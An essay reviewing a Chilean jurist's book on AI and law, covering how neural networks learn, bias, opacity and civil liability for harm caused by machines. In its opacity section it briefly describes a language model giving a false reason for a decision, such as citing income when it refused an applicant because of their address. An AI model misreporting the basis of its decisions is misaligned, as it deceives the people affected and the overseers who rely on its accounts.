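# Arcana Technicae: Carlos Amunátegui Perelló's book on law and artificial intelligence

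## What is the book, and how has it been received?

*Arcana Technicae: El derecho y la inteligencia artificial* is a 128-page introduction to artificial intelligence for lawyers by the Chilean jurist Carlos Amunátegui Perelló. The subtitle means "law and artificial intelligence". Amunátegui explains how AI works, asks how private law and fundamental rights apply to programs that make decisions, and considers the future of the legal profession. Tirant lo Blanch, a law publisher in Valencia, Spain, sells it as a paperback and an e-book. Jorge Balmaceda Hoyos notes in *Book Review* (2026), published in the law journal SCRIPTed, that the book has not been translated.

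The book belongs to the civil-law tradition, the family of code-based legal systems descended from Roman law, which includes those of Chile and Spain. These systems' rules on compensation for harm are in nineteenth-century civil codes. Paulina Navarrete Medina (2026), in *La incertidumbre causal en la responsabilidad por actuaciones de la inteligencia artificial*, explains that the codes are based on dealings between identifiable individuals, in which a victim could show fairly easily who had done what. A program that chooses its own actions, for reasons even its makers may be unable to reconstruct, does not fit this model well. According to Balmaceda Hoyos, Amunátegui treats AI as another stage in the law's long evolution and looks to Roman law for help with it.

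Amunátegui is a tenured professor of law at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile with a doctorate from Pompeu Fabra University. His publisher, Tirant lo Blanch, credits him with more than 150 articles and seven monographs on Roman and civil law, legal theory and new technologies, and says he helped design Chile's neurorights reform. The reform, Law 21.383 of October 2021, amended the Constitution to require that science and technology serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity, and that legislation protect brain activity and the information drawn from it (quoted in Felipe Diez Ringele, *Explorando la responsabilidad civil y el riesgo en el proyecto de ley*, 2024).

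### Two publication dates

Sources disagree on the year of publication. Tirant lo Blanch lists a paperback dated 21 April 2020, and an unofficial catalogue of courses at the author's university also lists the book as 2020 in its entry for *DDE3153 Derecho e Inteligencia Artificial*. Balmaceda Hoyos and Diez Ringele both cite it as 2021.

Does 2021 mark a revised text? Probably not. Tirant lists a single edition. The latest datable items that Balmaceda Hoyos reports from the book, leaving aside one comparison discussed below, are a French statute of March 2019 and a set of European ethics guidelines of April 2019. A text finished in early 2020 would look like that. An author revising in 2021 would have had newer material to hand, such as the European Parliament's resolution of October 2020 on civil liability for AI, which Diez Ringele discusses and Balmaceda Hoyos never mentions. (A short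 review leaves out a lot, so this is weak evidence.)

The catalogue date may be the outlier. On the same page, Tirant lists a commentary on the Chilean Civil Code that Amunátegui directed under 11 November 2022, while its biography of him dates that work to 2023. Tirant's listing dates can evidently precede the year on the title page, though the gap for the commentary may be only a few weeks, and the gap of eight months or more for *Arcana Technicae* is harder to explain. A reprint or the e-book would also account for the 2021 date. None of these explanations requires new content, so it seems safest to treat the book as a text of early 2020 that circulates under the year 2021.

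Balmaceda Hoyos's review describes Amunátegui as "echoing Hunter (2020)" in arguing that framing a legal problem and checking a program's output will remain human work. This refers to Dan Hunter's article "The Death of the Legal Profession and the Future of Law", in the fourth issue of the UNSW Law Journal for 2020. If Amunátegui had finished the book by April, he cannot have read the published article. The reviewer's footnote also cites only Hunter's article here, and no page of the book. The comparison is most likely the reviewer's own, like his earlier remark that the chapter "recalls" the work of Richard Susskind, a well-known writer on the future of lawyers.

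### The three chapters

Balmaceda Hoyos goes through the book in order, starting with the first chapter, which covers the technology. Amunátegui begins with the Dartmouth Conference of 1956, the usual starting point for histories of AI, and follows the field through its "summers and winters" of enthusiasm and disappointment. He explains neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are learned from examples, and describes what he sees as their limits, above all an inability to abstract or to manipulate concepts. He distinguishes expert systems, which apply rules written by people, from facial recognition, autonomous vehicles and the "Internet of Things" of networked objects. He then briefly describes deep learning and the main schools of research. The chapter closes with algorithmic bias, in which a program's outputs systematically disadvantage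 a group of people, and opacity, the difficulty of finding out why a trained system produced a given output. For both problems, Amunátegui turns to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a European Commission expert group published in 2019.

Balmaceda Hoyos calls the second chapter, "Artificial Intelligence in Law", "the analytical heart of the book". Part of it concerns the public values of due process, equality before the law, human dignity, proportionality and transparency. Amunátegui discusses these using *State v Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about risk-assessment software in criminal sentencing, and fairness programmes at Amazon and Google. In the rest, on private law, he discusses intellectual property in AI-generated works, whether an algorithm could have legal personality (the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which companies have as well as human beings), obligations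 and contracts, and compensation for harm. His analogies with Roman law also appear here.

In the third chapter, Amunátegui asks whether AI is the future of legal work or already its present. He surveys the automation of notarial functions, registries, archives and contract drafting; online dispute resolution like that used by eBay and Amazon; and software that predicts outcomes from legal data, which French law restricts. He holds that AI should not replace lawyers but may change how they reason and what they value in human judgment. He ends by proposing a legal curriculum with more analysis and ethics and less rote learning.

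Judging by page references in the review and in Diez Ringele, the account of what AI is and where it came from occupies pages 13 to 51, and the discussion of the profession has begun by page 97. That leaves about 45 pages for the second chapter.

### Praise and complaints

The SCRIPTed review appeared in June 2026, some six years after the publisher's date for the book. The reviewer, Balmaceda Hoyos, a researcher at the University of Galway, mentions no earlier review. He writes warmly of the book, calling it "elegant in design and rich in learning", and recommends it to judges, practitioners, academics and advanced students. He has two main reasons. English-language writing dominates the field, and the book gives Spanish-speaking lawyers a way into it that makes sense in terms of their own legal tradition. Amunátegui also uses comparisons with Roman law to help bring together subjects that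 other writers tend to treat separately, such as copyright, contract, personality and liability.

Balmaceda Hoyos also makes three general complaints, all of which he considers minor. One is that the book is too short to have much critical depth. He would have liked more on the limits of explaining what an AI system does, for example, and a closer look at how companies define fairness for themselves. This is true but not very damaging, since an author with 45 pages for sentencing software, copyright, legal personality, contract and tort can do little more than introduce each subject. The lack of space matters more where Amunátegui makes proposals. Going by Diez Ringele's references, two distinct proposals about liability appear on four consecutive pages, which can't leave much room for objections.

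He also finds too little engagement with rival theories, naming critical algorithm studies (research on the social assumptions and power relations behind algorithms) and feminist legal theory. The complaint seems fair about bias but rather weak otherwise. A primer need not survey either field, but bias is one of the two problems that Amunátegui himself picks out at the end of his first chapter, and scholars in both fields have written a good deal about who suffers from it. The book could easily have included a page of references to their work.

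The lack of Latin American material seems the most serious of the three, given the book's readers. Apart from some Chilean legislation, the examples in the review come from Wisconsin, France, the European Union and large American companies. This is partly excusable because there was little Chilean law on AI to discuss in 2020. Chile adopted a national AI policy only in 2021, and the AI bill that Balmaceda Hoyos cites as a reason to read the book today was introduced in May 2024. As late as 2024, three Chilean lawyers, Jaramillo Charles, Micheli Basualto and Zurita Torres, reported in *Algunas consecuencias jurídicas de la inteligencia artificial considerada como persona* that they had found no Chilean judgment on liability for harm by AI, and instead used two Californian verdicts about Tesla's driver-assistance software. But the book could still have discussed the region's courts and economies,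 and Balmaceda Hoyos is right that it should have, since its introduction announces a comparative aim. For a future edition, he suggests adding Argentina, where courts already use AI, and China.

He does not mention the book's age, which matters more to someone choosing an introduction today than any of the three complaints. He calls the account of deep learning "short yet accurate" but never mentions large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Most people now mean these models when they talk about AI, and the general public began using them only after the book came out. He also repeats, without comment, the view that no machine can yet match human judgment, ethical reflection or conceptual abstraction.

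### Who cites it

Balmaceda Hoyos concludes that the book has become "a reference point" in Spanish-language scholarship on AI and law. Recent articles by Chilean lawyers only modestly support that claim.

Diez Ringele, who teaches civil law at the Universidad del Desarrollo in Chile, uses the book most. His 2024 article on the AI bill cites it in five footnotes, three times as an introduction. He refers readers to it for what AI is and for its history, and cites it on the difficulty of defining AI and on autonomy, meaning that a system can "decide" between possible actions on the basis of its own data. The note on autonomy also cites two other authorities. Diez Ringele calls the book "eminent" and its overview "eloquent", though he also describes two other studies in the article as "eloquent".

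In the other two footnotes, he engages with Amunátegui's views on liability. He adopts Amunátegui's point that, under consumer law, a consumer who has had to pay for harm caused by an AI system can recover the money from the producer or importer. He gives half a sentence to Amunátegui's other suggestion, which adapts an old Roman action for harm done by animals. He prefers a different approach but doesn't argue against this one.

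The book is also used in teaching, at least at Amunátegui's own university. The course entry for *DDE3153 Derecho e Inteligencia Artificial* lists it as reading alongside Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard computer-science textbook.

Other articles on related questions don't cite the book, including two in the same issue of the journal *Actualidad Jurídica* as Diez Ringele's. Isabel Wigg Sotomayor's *Panorama del fenómeno de la inteligencia artificial* (2024) surveys ways of assigning liability for AI and spends several paragraphs on the analogy with animals. She finds it unconvincing because an animal acts on instinct and a robot on code and data. This is the closest these articles come to a debate with Amunátegui, but she attributes the analogy only to "those who" propose it. Jaramillo Charles and colleagues ask whether an AI system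 could be a legal person, a topic of Amunátegui's second chapter. They don't cite the book either, although two of the three hold law degrees from his university.

All four articles, including Navarrete Medina's, cite another Chilean text from 2020, a journal article by Carlos Araya Paz on the legal challenges of AI in Chile. Araya Paz's article is available online, while the e-book of *Arcana Technicae* costs 22 euros, which may explain most of the difference in citations. Four articles, all on liability or personality, are a small sample, and they don't measure how many students or judges have read the book.

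Navarrete Medina's bibliography lists a 2023 chapter by Amunátegui on non-contractual liability and AI, rather than Arcana Technicae. The chapter is thirteen pages long and covers only that subject, so a specialist who wants to argue with him about liability can start from a later and fuller text than the book.

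## How does the book explain AI, and is the account still right?

Amunátegui's history of AI begins at the Dartmouth Conference, for which John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence". Over the following decades, two camps disagreed about how to build an intelligent program.

One camp wrote the rules themselves. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built an early example, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. Expert systems came out of this tradition. A bank's specialists might write the rule "refuse anyone who has missed three payments", and the program would apply it. The other camp wanted programs to learn from examples. Their idea is older than the Dartmouth meeting, since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a neuron in 1943. According to *Una breve mirada al estado actual de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2020), an overview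 from Amunátegui's university, Frank Rosenblatt developed the first algorithm for supervised learning, the perceptron, in 1958. Supervised learning means learning from examples that come with the right answer. Neural networks overtook written rules only in the 2010s, once programmers had enough data and computing power to train networks with many layers, which is called "deep learning".

The distinction between the two methods is still sound and is probably the most useful thing in the chapter for a lawyer. Anyone who wants to know why an expert system refused a loan can read the rule and ask who wrote it, whereas a neural network contains no such rule.

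Amunátegui's survey of applications has aged less well. The items Balmaceda Hoyos lists from it are different kinds of thing. An expert system is a method, facial recognition is a task, and the Internet of Things is a network of devices that may involve no AI. Mixing them did little harm in 2020, when most AI products did one job. But the same large language model can now draft a contract, check a sum and describe a photograph, so a lawyer can infer much less about what a program is from the task it is doing.

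### How a neural network learns

This example is invented and doesn't come from the book. Suppose a bank wants a program to score loan applicants, where 1 means "lend" and 0 means "refuse". The program has two inputs, whether the applicant has a steady job and whether the applicant lives in a district named Riverside, each recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It multiplies each input by a number, called its weight, and adds the results. The weights start at arbitrary values, say 0.6 for the job and 0.2 for Riverside.

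The first applicant in the bank's records has a steady job and lives in Riverside, so the output is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A loan officer refused this person, and the program uses the officer's decision as the right answer. A refusal counts as 0, so the error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. To correct each weight, the program multiplies the error by that weight's input and by the learning rate, a small number (here 0.25), then adds the result to the weight. Both corrections come to 0.25 × (−0.8) × 1 = −0.2. The job weight falls to 0.4 and the Riverside weight to 0. The same applicant would now score 0.4, which is closer to the officer's decision.

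The second applicant has a steady job, lives elsewhere and got the loan. The output is 0.4, the error is 0.6, and the job weight rises by 0.25 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.15. The Riverside weight does not change because its input was 0. If the program keeps repeating these two records, the job weight settles at 1 and the Riverside weight at −1.

| Stage | Job weight | Riverside weight | Score with a job, in Riverside | Score with a job, elsewhere |
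|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| After the first correction | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After the second applicant | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| After many repetitions | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Real networks do this on a much larger scale, with many units arranged in layers. Each unit makes a further simple adjustment to its result and passes it to units in the next layer. Training works backwards from the final error to find how much each weight contributed to it. A large language model has billions of weights, and for most of its training the right answer is the next fragment of a text. An introduction from 2020 that explains weights, errors and corrections therefore still describes how today's systems learn.

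### Can a neural network handle concepts?

This arithmetic doesn't look much like thinking, and in 2020 many people expected it to reach a limit fairly soon. Balmaceda Hoyos reports that Amunátegui places the limit at concepts, which he says neural networks cannot abstract or manipulate. This is the chapter's main technical claim, and it matters for the rest of the book because Amunátegui also expects legal judgment to remain human work. Balmaceda Hoyos doesn't explain in the review what this inability is. Amunátegui could mean that networks can't reason validly through many steps, that they can't apply what they have learned to new cases, or that they have no inner grasp of the ideas they work with.

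If he means that networks can't reason validly through many steps, he is wrong. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that he found it with Claude, Anthropic's large language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and ran the proof through several independent checkers. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

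Lean did not do the reasoning, since its checks only accept or reject steps that someone else has proposed. A better reply is that Alpöge may have supplied the concepts and Claude the labour, but this is harder to maintain about Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In 3-SAT, the task is to find out whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables meets a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination can take $2^n$ attempts, and researchers widely assumed that nobody could do fundamentally better. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the hypothesis as the claim that the time needed in the worst case is exponential. Anthropic's algorithm disproves this, because its exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were the square root of n, for instance, going from 100 variables to 400 would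 raise it from 10 to 20, instead of from 100 to 400. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is a harder problem.

An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens (fragments of text) with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Anthropic adds that OpenAI has reported a similar result, which one of its internal models had reached independently. It is hard to see how a person or a machine could overturn a standard assumption about computation without manipulating concepts in some useful sense.

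Some earlier sceptics have changed their minds. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked for several weeks on an open problem before learning that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. He called this a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" in remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

The reading about new cases is only partly wrong. Networks can go beyond the examples in their training data, since nobody had solved these problems before, but they may do so unreliably. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Their accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points on average and by 19.8 points in law. The researchers conclude that a meaningful part of the models' performance came from familiarity with the published wording.

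There are reasons to be careful with the figure for law. The same researchers found the most signs of leaked test questions in science and technical subjects, so leakage doesn't fully explain why results in law fell so far. Rewording a legal question can also change its correct answer. The study appeared in March 2026, but the models it tested included DeepSeek-R1, first released in January 2025, so it is weak evidence about the best current models.

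More recently, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. The weakest of the 12 models compared in most detail scored 18.6% on this measure, although it got at least one answer right in nearly every family.

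Part of this gap is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so the failures are mostly not failures of abstraction. However, the final version of the test has no questions on analogical reasoning (A is to B as C is to D), which was on the original list of skills.

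So the book's account now holds only as a claim about reliability. Current models can apply ideas to new cases, but even the best sometimes fail on an easy variant of a question they have just answered. Amunátegui's readers would expect programs that recognise images well and fail at abstract thought, which is close to the opposite. A lawyer who relied on the chapter today would probably check a model's reasoning closely but trust its description of a photograph, which may be less reliable than the reasoning.

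The remaining claim is that networks lack an inner grasp of concepts. If "grasp" means conscious understanding, this could still be true, because neither a proof nor an exam score can show whether a network has it. But then the claim can't be used to predict which tasks a network will fail at, including legal ones. If "grasp" means being able to use a concept correctly in new arguments, the results on 3-SAT and the Riemann hypothesis show that networks have it, at least in mathematics.

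The claim was common when Amunátegui wrote, and it described the networks of that time much better than it describes today's. If Balmaceda Hoyos reports him correctly, Amunátegui mistook a limit of existing networks for a limit of neural networks in general.

### Bias

Amunátegui's treatment of bias and opacity has aged better, because both problems follow from the way networks learn. In the bank example, the program learned a rule against Riverside from the loan officers' past decisions, though nobody wrote one. The trained program reproduces those decisions perfectly, so by the bank's measure it makes no errors. If most people in Riverside belong to an ethnic minority, the program also disadvantages that minority, even though nobody entered any applicant's ethnicity.

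Bias can also arise without any prejudice in the records. Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist whose case appears in *¿Por qué deberían importarnos?*, found that commercial facial-recognition systems from Amazon, IBM and Microsoft worked better on her white friends' faces than on hers. The usual explanation for such results is that developers trained the systems mainly on photographs of lighter-skinned people. Most of the corrections to the network's weights then come from those faces, so the network is adjusted less for others.

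Balmaceda Hoyos doesn't list the remedies that Amunátegui takes from the European expert group's voluntary ethics guidelines, but two of the group's seven requirements match the two problems he raises. Under the requirement on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, developers should remove discriminatory bias when they collect data, where possible, and consult the people a system may affect. Under the transparency requirement, they should document their data and methods, tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and be able to explain decisions that significantly affect someone's life.

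The advice on data is sensible but hard to follow. The bank could delete the Riverside column, but an applicant's school or employer may reveal much the same information, and a larger network would learn the pattern from those. The deeper problem is that the bank used its officers' decisions as the right answers. It could instead train the program on who repaid their loans, but it has repayment records only for people who received loans, and its officers lent to nobody in Riverside.

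### Opacity

When the bank's program has only two weights, anyone can see what it has learned, because the −1 is labelled "Riverside". Most weights in a large network have no such label. They connect units in the middle layers to each other, and each weight's effect depends on thousands of others. The bank could print out every weight and still be unable to tell an applicant why the program refused the loan.

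Balmaceda Hoyos's wish that the book said more about the limits of explaining such systems therefore seems a significant criticism, since the European remedy for opacity relies heavily on explanation. The philosopher Andrés Páez (2025), in *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático*, points out that there is no standard definition of a transparent algorithm. He adds that people rarely discuss the technical limits of methods for opening the "black box", and that the popular idea that transparency makes people trust AI is more an assumption than an empirical finding.

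Some methods work without looking inside the program. The bank could change one input and run the program again. If the same applicant scores 0 with a Riverside address and 1 without it, the address made the difference, and a court could use that fact. This test wouldn't explain how the program came to treat the address that way, and it is harder to apply when the input is a fifty-page file instead of two numbers.

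A language model can also state its reasons, but its explanation may not be accurate. The model produces the explanation in the same way as the rest of its output, and training it to write plausible text doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches the calculation behind the decision. A model that rejected an applicant because of their address could give their income as the reason.

The mathematics of late 2026 shows how little people may understand a proof that is correct. Anyone can download the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and check it, but explaining it is harder. Two days after its release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, which reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements and proved none of them outright. The listing for Anthropic's 3-SAT paper describes the human understanding of its text as "some parts". The network that produced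 these arguments is even harder to follow, since the arguments are finished and their makers set them out step by step.

Mathematicians can live with this for a while because they can use Lean to check that the proof is right, but no program can check whether a borrower was refused a loan fairly. The expert group foresaw that some systems would be hard to explain, and for those it recommended records, audits and honest communication about what the system can do. A lawyer dealing with a large network will probably find these measures more useful than the demand for an explanation.

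## Who should answer for what a machine does?

In private law, courts usually look for a person's will or fault. A contract binds people because they agreed to it, and under the general rule in codes such as Chile's, people pay for harm they caused carelessly or on purpose. A program that orders goods or steers a robot has no will and cannot be careless, though its maker, owner or user can be, so lawyers have to decide whose will or carelessness counts, or find a rule that requires neither.

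Amunátegui discusses this question in the private-law part of his second chapter. Balmaceda Hoyos praises the Roman comparisons there but names none of them, and he doesn't report what Amunátegui concludes about contracts, copyright or legal personality. Diez Ringele gives more detail on two of the book's arguments about harm. In a newspaper column, *Consciencia, personalidad e Inteligencia Artificial*, Amunátegui (2020) also considers giving machines a legal status of their own. The column appeared on 3 September, about four months after the publisher's date for the book, so it is good evidence of what he thought that year but not of what the book contains.

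### Contracts and AI-made works

In the column, Amunátegui asks what effect a contract has when something without a will makes it. Existing law already covers simple programs. If a café owner sets a program to reorder coffee whenever stocks fall below ten kilos, a court can treat each order as the owner's own because the owner chose the rule.

The question is harder for artificial agents, which make decisions with legal consequences without a person approving each one. Suppose the owner tells an agent to keep the café supplied, and it signs a two-year lease on a coffee machine. The owner wanted supplies but never considered this lease. A court could still enforce it, because the owner put the agent to work and the leasing company couldn't have known its instructions. That result seems sensible, but it depends on who should bear the risk and hardly at all on what anyone wanted. Ramos-Zaga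 (2026), in *Agentes basados en IA con capacidad ejecutiva autónoma*, argues that agents built on large language models cast doubt on whether the civil law's division between persons and things is still enough.

Ownership of AI-made works raises a similar difficulty, since copyright normally requires a human author. If someone types one line and a program produces a novel, the author could be the user, the developer or nobody. Giving the copyright to the program would settle little, because a person would still have to license the novel and receive the money. Legislators can leave such a work free for everyone to use, but they have no equivalent option for harm, because someone always bears the loss, even if it is only the victim.

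### The robot as an animal

Suppose Ana buys a household robot, and it breaks her neighbour Bruno's vase, worth 100. Under fault liability, Bruno has to prove that somebody was careless and that the carelessness broke the vase. If he can prove that it broke because Ana ignored a warning light, for example, she pays him 100. If nobody can reconstruct why the robot took its path, he may be unable to prove anything, and then he bears the whole loss.

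According to Diez Ringele, Amunátegui's suggestion about animals (pages 88 and 89) relies on a form of liability that essentially preserves the Roman *actio de pauperie*. This is the only Roman comparison in the book that either writer identifies.

Under the Roman action, the victim could sue the animal's owner without showing fault, and the owner had to pay for the damage or hand over the animal. The jurist Ulpian explained that an animal cannot commit a wrong because it lacks reason. The action appeals to lawyers thinking about AI because it compensated people for harm done by something that could not be at fault.

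The details fit less well. The action applied when an animal had acted against its nature, as when a horse kicked someone who was stroking it. A judge would struggle to say what is natural for a robot whose behaviour changes with each software update. The owner's right to hand over the animal would also be bad for Bruno, because if the robot is worth 20, Ana will give him the robot and he will still be 80 short.

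The modern Chilean rule has no such option. Under article 2326 of the Civil Code, the owner of an animal pays unless the harm was not her fault or the fault of whoever was minding it. Ana would have to prove that she had been careful, whereas the ordinary rule requires Bruno to prove that she was careless. Under the stricter article 2327, someone who keeps a fierce animal that is no use for guarding or working land cannot avoid liability by arguing that the harm was unavoidable.

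Article 2326 would help Bruno a good deal, unless Ana can prove that she took every sensible precaution. But Diez Ringele notes that Chilean law, unlike French law, presumes fault for harm caused by things only in the cases that the Code lists, so a court would have to stretch the rule on animals to cover machines. He doesn't discuss whether it could. Wigg Sotomayor's objection, that animals act on instinct and robots on code, seems less serious. The rule puts the loss on the keeper because she keeps something hard to control and benefits from it, and that reason applies to Ana whatever moves the robot.

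### An estate for the machine

The proposal in the column goes further. Amunátegui first argues that lawyers don't need to define AI before regulating it. They have no satisfactory definition of death or humanity either, though both have important legal consequences. He cites a Roman maxim that every definition is dangerous and recommends building rules from cases, using ideas already in the legal system.

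This is right for Bruno's claim, because the court needs to know who kept the robot and what happened to the vase but doesn't have to decide whether the robot is intelligent. But a company with duties to perform before it sells a product needs to know in advance whether the statute covers that product. The Chilean AI bill therefore defines an "AI system", and *Problemas para la puesta en práctica del régimen de responsabilidad civil* (Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern, 2025) shows that it does so in the same terms as the EU's AI Act.

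Amunátegui suggests that it would not be absurd to give artificial agents a legal status like a company's or an unclaimed inheritance's. A stable estate, a fund of assets and debts that the law treats as a single unit, could then pay for what they do. He doesn't say who would supply the assets or whether the owner would also be liable.

The European Parliament had suggested a similar idea in February 2017. Pelloso (2023), in *Domination and Submission*, quotes its suggestion that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons responsible for repairing any damage they may cause". The European Commission did not adopt the idea, and in April 2018 AI experts published an open letter against it. One of their reasons, Pelloso reports, was that a status modelled on natural persons would give robots all the human rights that EU law guarantees. This objection does not apply to Amunátegui's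 version, because he chose other models and expressly refuses machines fundamental rights.

The comparison with companies has a different weakness. People set companies up, put money into them and run them for human ends, and it isn't clear who would do this for a robot. Pelloso describes a scheme by the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern for running a company without such people. A founder creates a limited liability company, adopts an agreement that it will act as an algorithm determines, transfers the algorithm and its equipment to the company, and resigns, leaving it with property but no members. If Bayern is right about American law, something close to Amunátegui's proposal is possible in the United States without a new legal status. The danger is that nobody would have a reason to keep money in the company for victims.

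An unclaimed inheritance is the better proof that debts can be paid from assets nobody owns. The property has no owner until an heir accepts it, but a court can appoint a curator to manage it, and creditors can claim against it. However, the dead person has already supplied those assets, while a robot starts with nothing, and whoever has to fund it will want to put in as little as possible.

Suppose Ana's robot causes Bruno a loss of 100 but has an estate of only 30. Bruno receives 30 and is left 70 short. If Ana must pay the other 70, he recovers everything, but the court must again decide when an owner should pay. Compulsory insurance for the full 100 would cover Bruno's loss without making the robot a legal person, just as car owners already have to buy insurance even though cars are not legal persons.

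It is also unclear what the estate would belong to. A household robot is a single object, but a language model can run in thousands of copies at once, and its developer may replace it within months. A single bad accident could use up an estate shared by all the copies, leaving nothing for later victims, but if each copy had its own estate, most would be nearly empty.

Writers on AI often draw a comparison with another Roman institution, the business run by a slave, although neither Balmaceda Hoyos nor Diez Ringele attributes this comparison to Amunátegui. A slave could not own property, but the owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for him to trade with. A supplier whom the slave failed to pay could sue the owner, but generally only up to the value of the fund. An owner who had put the slave in charge of a shop owed the shop's debts in full.

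This worked because suppliers could ask about the fund before giving credit. Bruno never chose to deal with the robot and had no chance to ask. The Romans themselves did not limit claims for wrongful damage to the fund, and the owner had to pay or hand over the slave. The slave also had a reason to look after the money, since he might hope to buy his freedom with it, but a robot has no such reason. An estate of 30 might therefore suit a program that trades with businesses able to check its balance, but it is a poor way to deal with accidents.

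Amunátegui may have become more cautious. Pelloso cites his 2023 chapter "Legal Status of Artificial Agents" to support the view that AI systems are still mere corporeal things under traditional legal categories. Amunátegui need not have changed his mind, because he could describe the existing categories and still think legislators might add one. The term "corporeal thing" fits Ana's robot much better than a language model on a distant server.

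### Rights and suffering

Amunátegui opposes giving machines fundamental rights because the law usually gives such protection to beings that can experience the world and suffer, and an algorithm does neither. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within hours in 2016 after it praised Hitler and propositioned users. If Tay had been human, he writes, we would have had to put up with the outbursts.

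The link between rights and suffering has exceptions. Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern treat companies as holders of constitutional rights in Chile, and Pelloso describes the rights that Ecuador's constitution gives to nature. Companies and rivers don't suffer. These cases are consistent with Amunátegui's claim, which is only that suffering is the usual reason for granting rights, but they do mean that a machine's lack of feeling isn't enough to settle whether it should have them.

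His claim that algorithms don't suffer is less secure. He argues that we don't know what consciousness is and are therefore unlikely to reproduce it, and he calls the idea that it will emerge from enough connections "magical thinking". But people baked with yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. And without knowing what consciousness is, we can't be certain that a program lacks it. His remark that trees apparently have a form of consciousness without neural networks further weakens his claim, since it suggests that consciousness can occur in things very unlike us. Whether AI systems could suffer is now disputed.

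Fortunately, the estate does not depend on the answer. A company can owe Bruno 100 without feeling anything, and a robot's estate could too.

### Recovering the money from the manufacturer

Ana is also a consumer, because she bought the robot for her home. As Diez Ringele reports it, Amunátegui's argument on pages 90 and 91 of the book is that once Ana has paid Bruno 100, article 47 of Chile's consumer-protection statute, Law 19.496, would let her recover the money from the producer, the importer or the first distributor. Their liability is joint, so she could demand the full amount from any of them.

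Diez Ringele is inconsistent about who must be the consumer. He first says it must be the victim and then, in the same sentence, the person held liable. The second version makes more sense, because the person held liable has paid and needs the money back.

Article 47 is narrower than this summary suggests. It applies only after a court or the competent authority has declared a product dangerous, or toxic at harmful levels, and one broken vase is unlikely to lead to such a declaration. A supplier also escapes liability if it shows that it took the precautions required by law and any other care the product needed. Ana would also have to argue that her loss, a debt to a neighbour, is harm that comes from consuming the product, as the article requires.

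If article 47 doesn't cover her case, the rest of the statute probably won't help her against a manufacturer. Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern report that in July 2024 Chile's Supreme Court held that a business is liable under this law only to consumers it has a contract with, unless a provision expressly makes an exception. Article 47 makes such an exception, so Amunátegui's argument still holds, but only for products that meet the article's conditions.

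The table shows who ends up bearing the loss of 100, leaving aside legal costs.

| Rule | Bruno | Ana | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability, no fault proved | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault liability, Ana's fault proved | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ana pays, then recovers from the importer under article 47 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Roman action, Ana hands over a robot worth 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Robot estate of 30, funded by Ana, with no other claim | 70 | 30 | 0 |

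If the estate replaced fault liability, Bruno would gain on average only if his chance of proving fault was below 30%. Recourse under article 47 doesn't improve his position. It moves the loss to a business that can spread it over many sales, but only after Bruno has won against Ana. If her own claim fails, she bears the loss.

### What legislators have done since

European legislators have moved away from treating machines as electronic persons and towards holding the businesses behind them liable. In October 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability, under which the defendant pays without proof of carelessness, for operators of high-risk AI, and fault liability for the rest. The Commission preferred to keep fault liability and make fault easier to prove. Diez Ringele explains that its proposal of September 2022 would have let victims obtain evidence from companies and let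 courts presume the causal link once a victim had shown fault. Torres Mac-Pherson, Salgado Alonso and Villarroel Contreras (2025), in *Responsabilidad civil por daños provenientes de ilícitos*, date the proposal's withdrawal to February 2025.

The EU adopted a new product liability directive in October 2024, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. Torres Mac-Pherson and colleagues pick out three changes: "product" now includes software, claimants can sue businesses all along the supply chain, and courts may presume a defect or a causal link until the defendant disproves it. In an EU country, Bruno could claim his 100 from the importer of a foreign robot, without suing Ana or proving that anyone was careless. The robot would still have to be defective, though, and a reasonably safe robot may sometimes break a vase.

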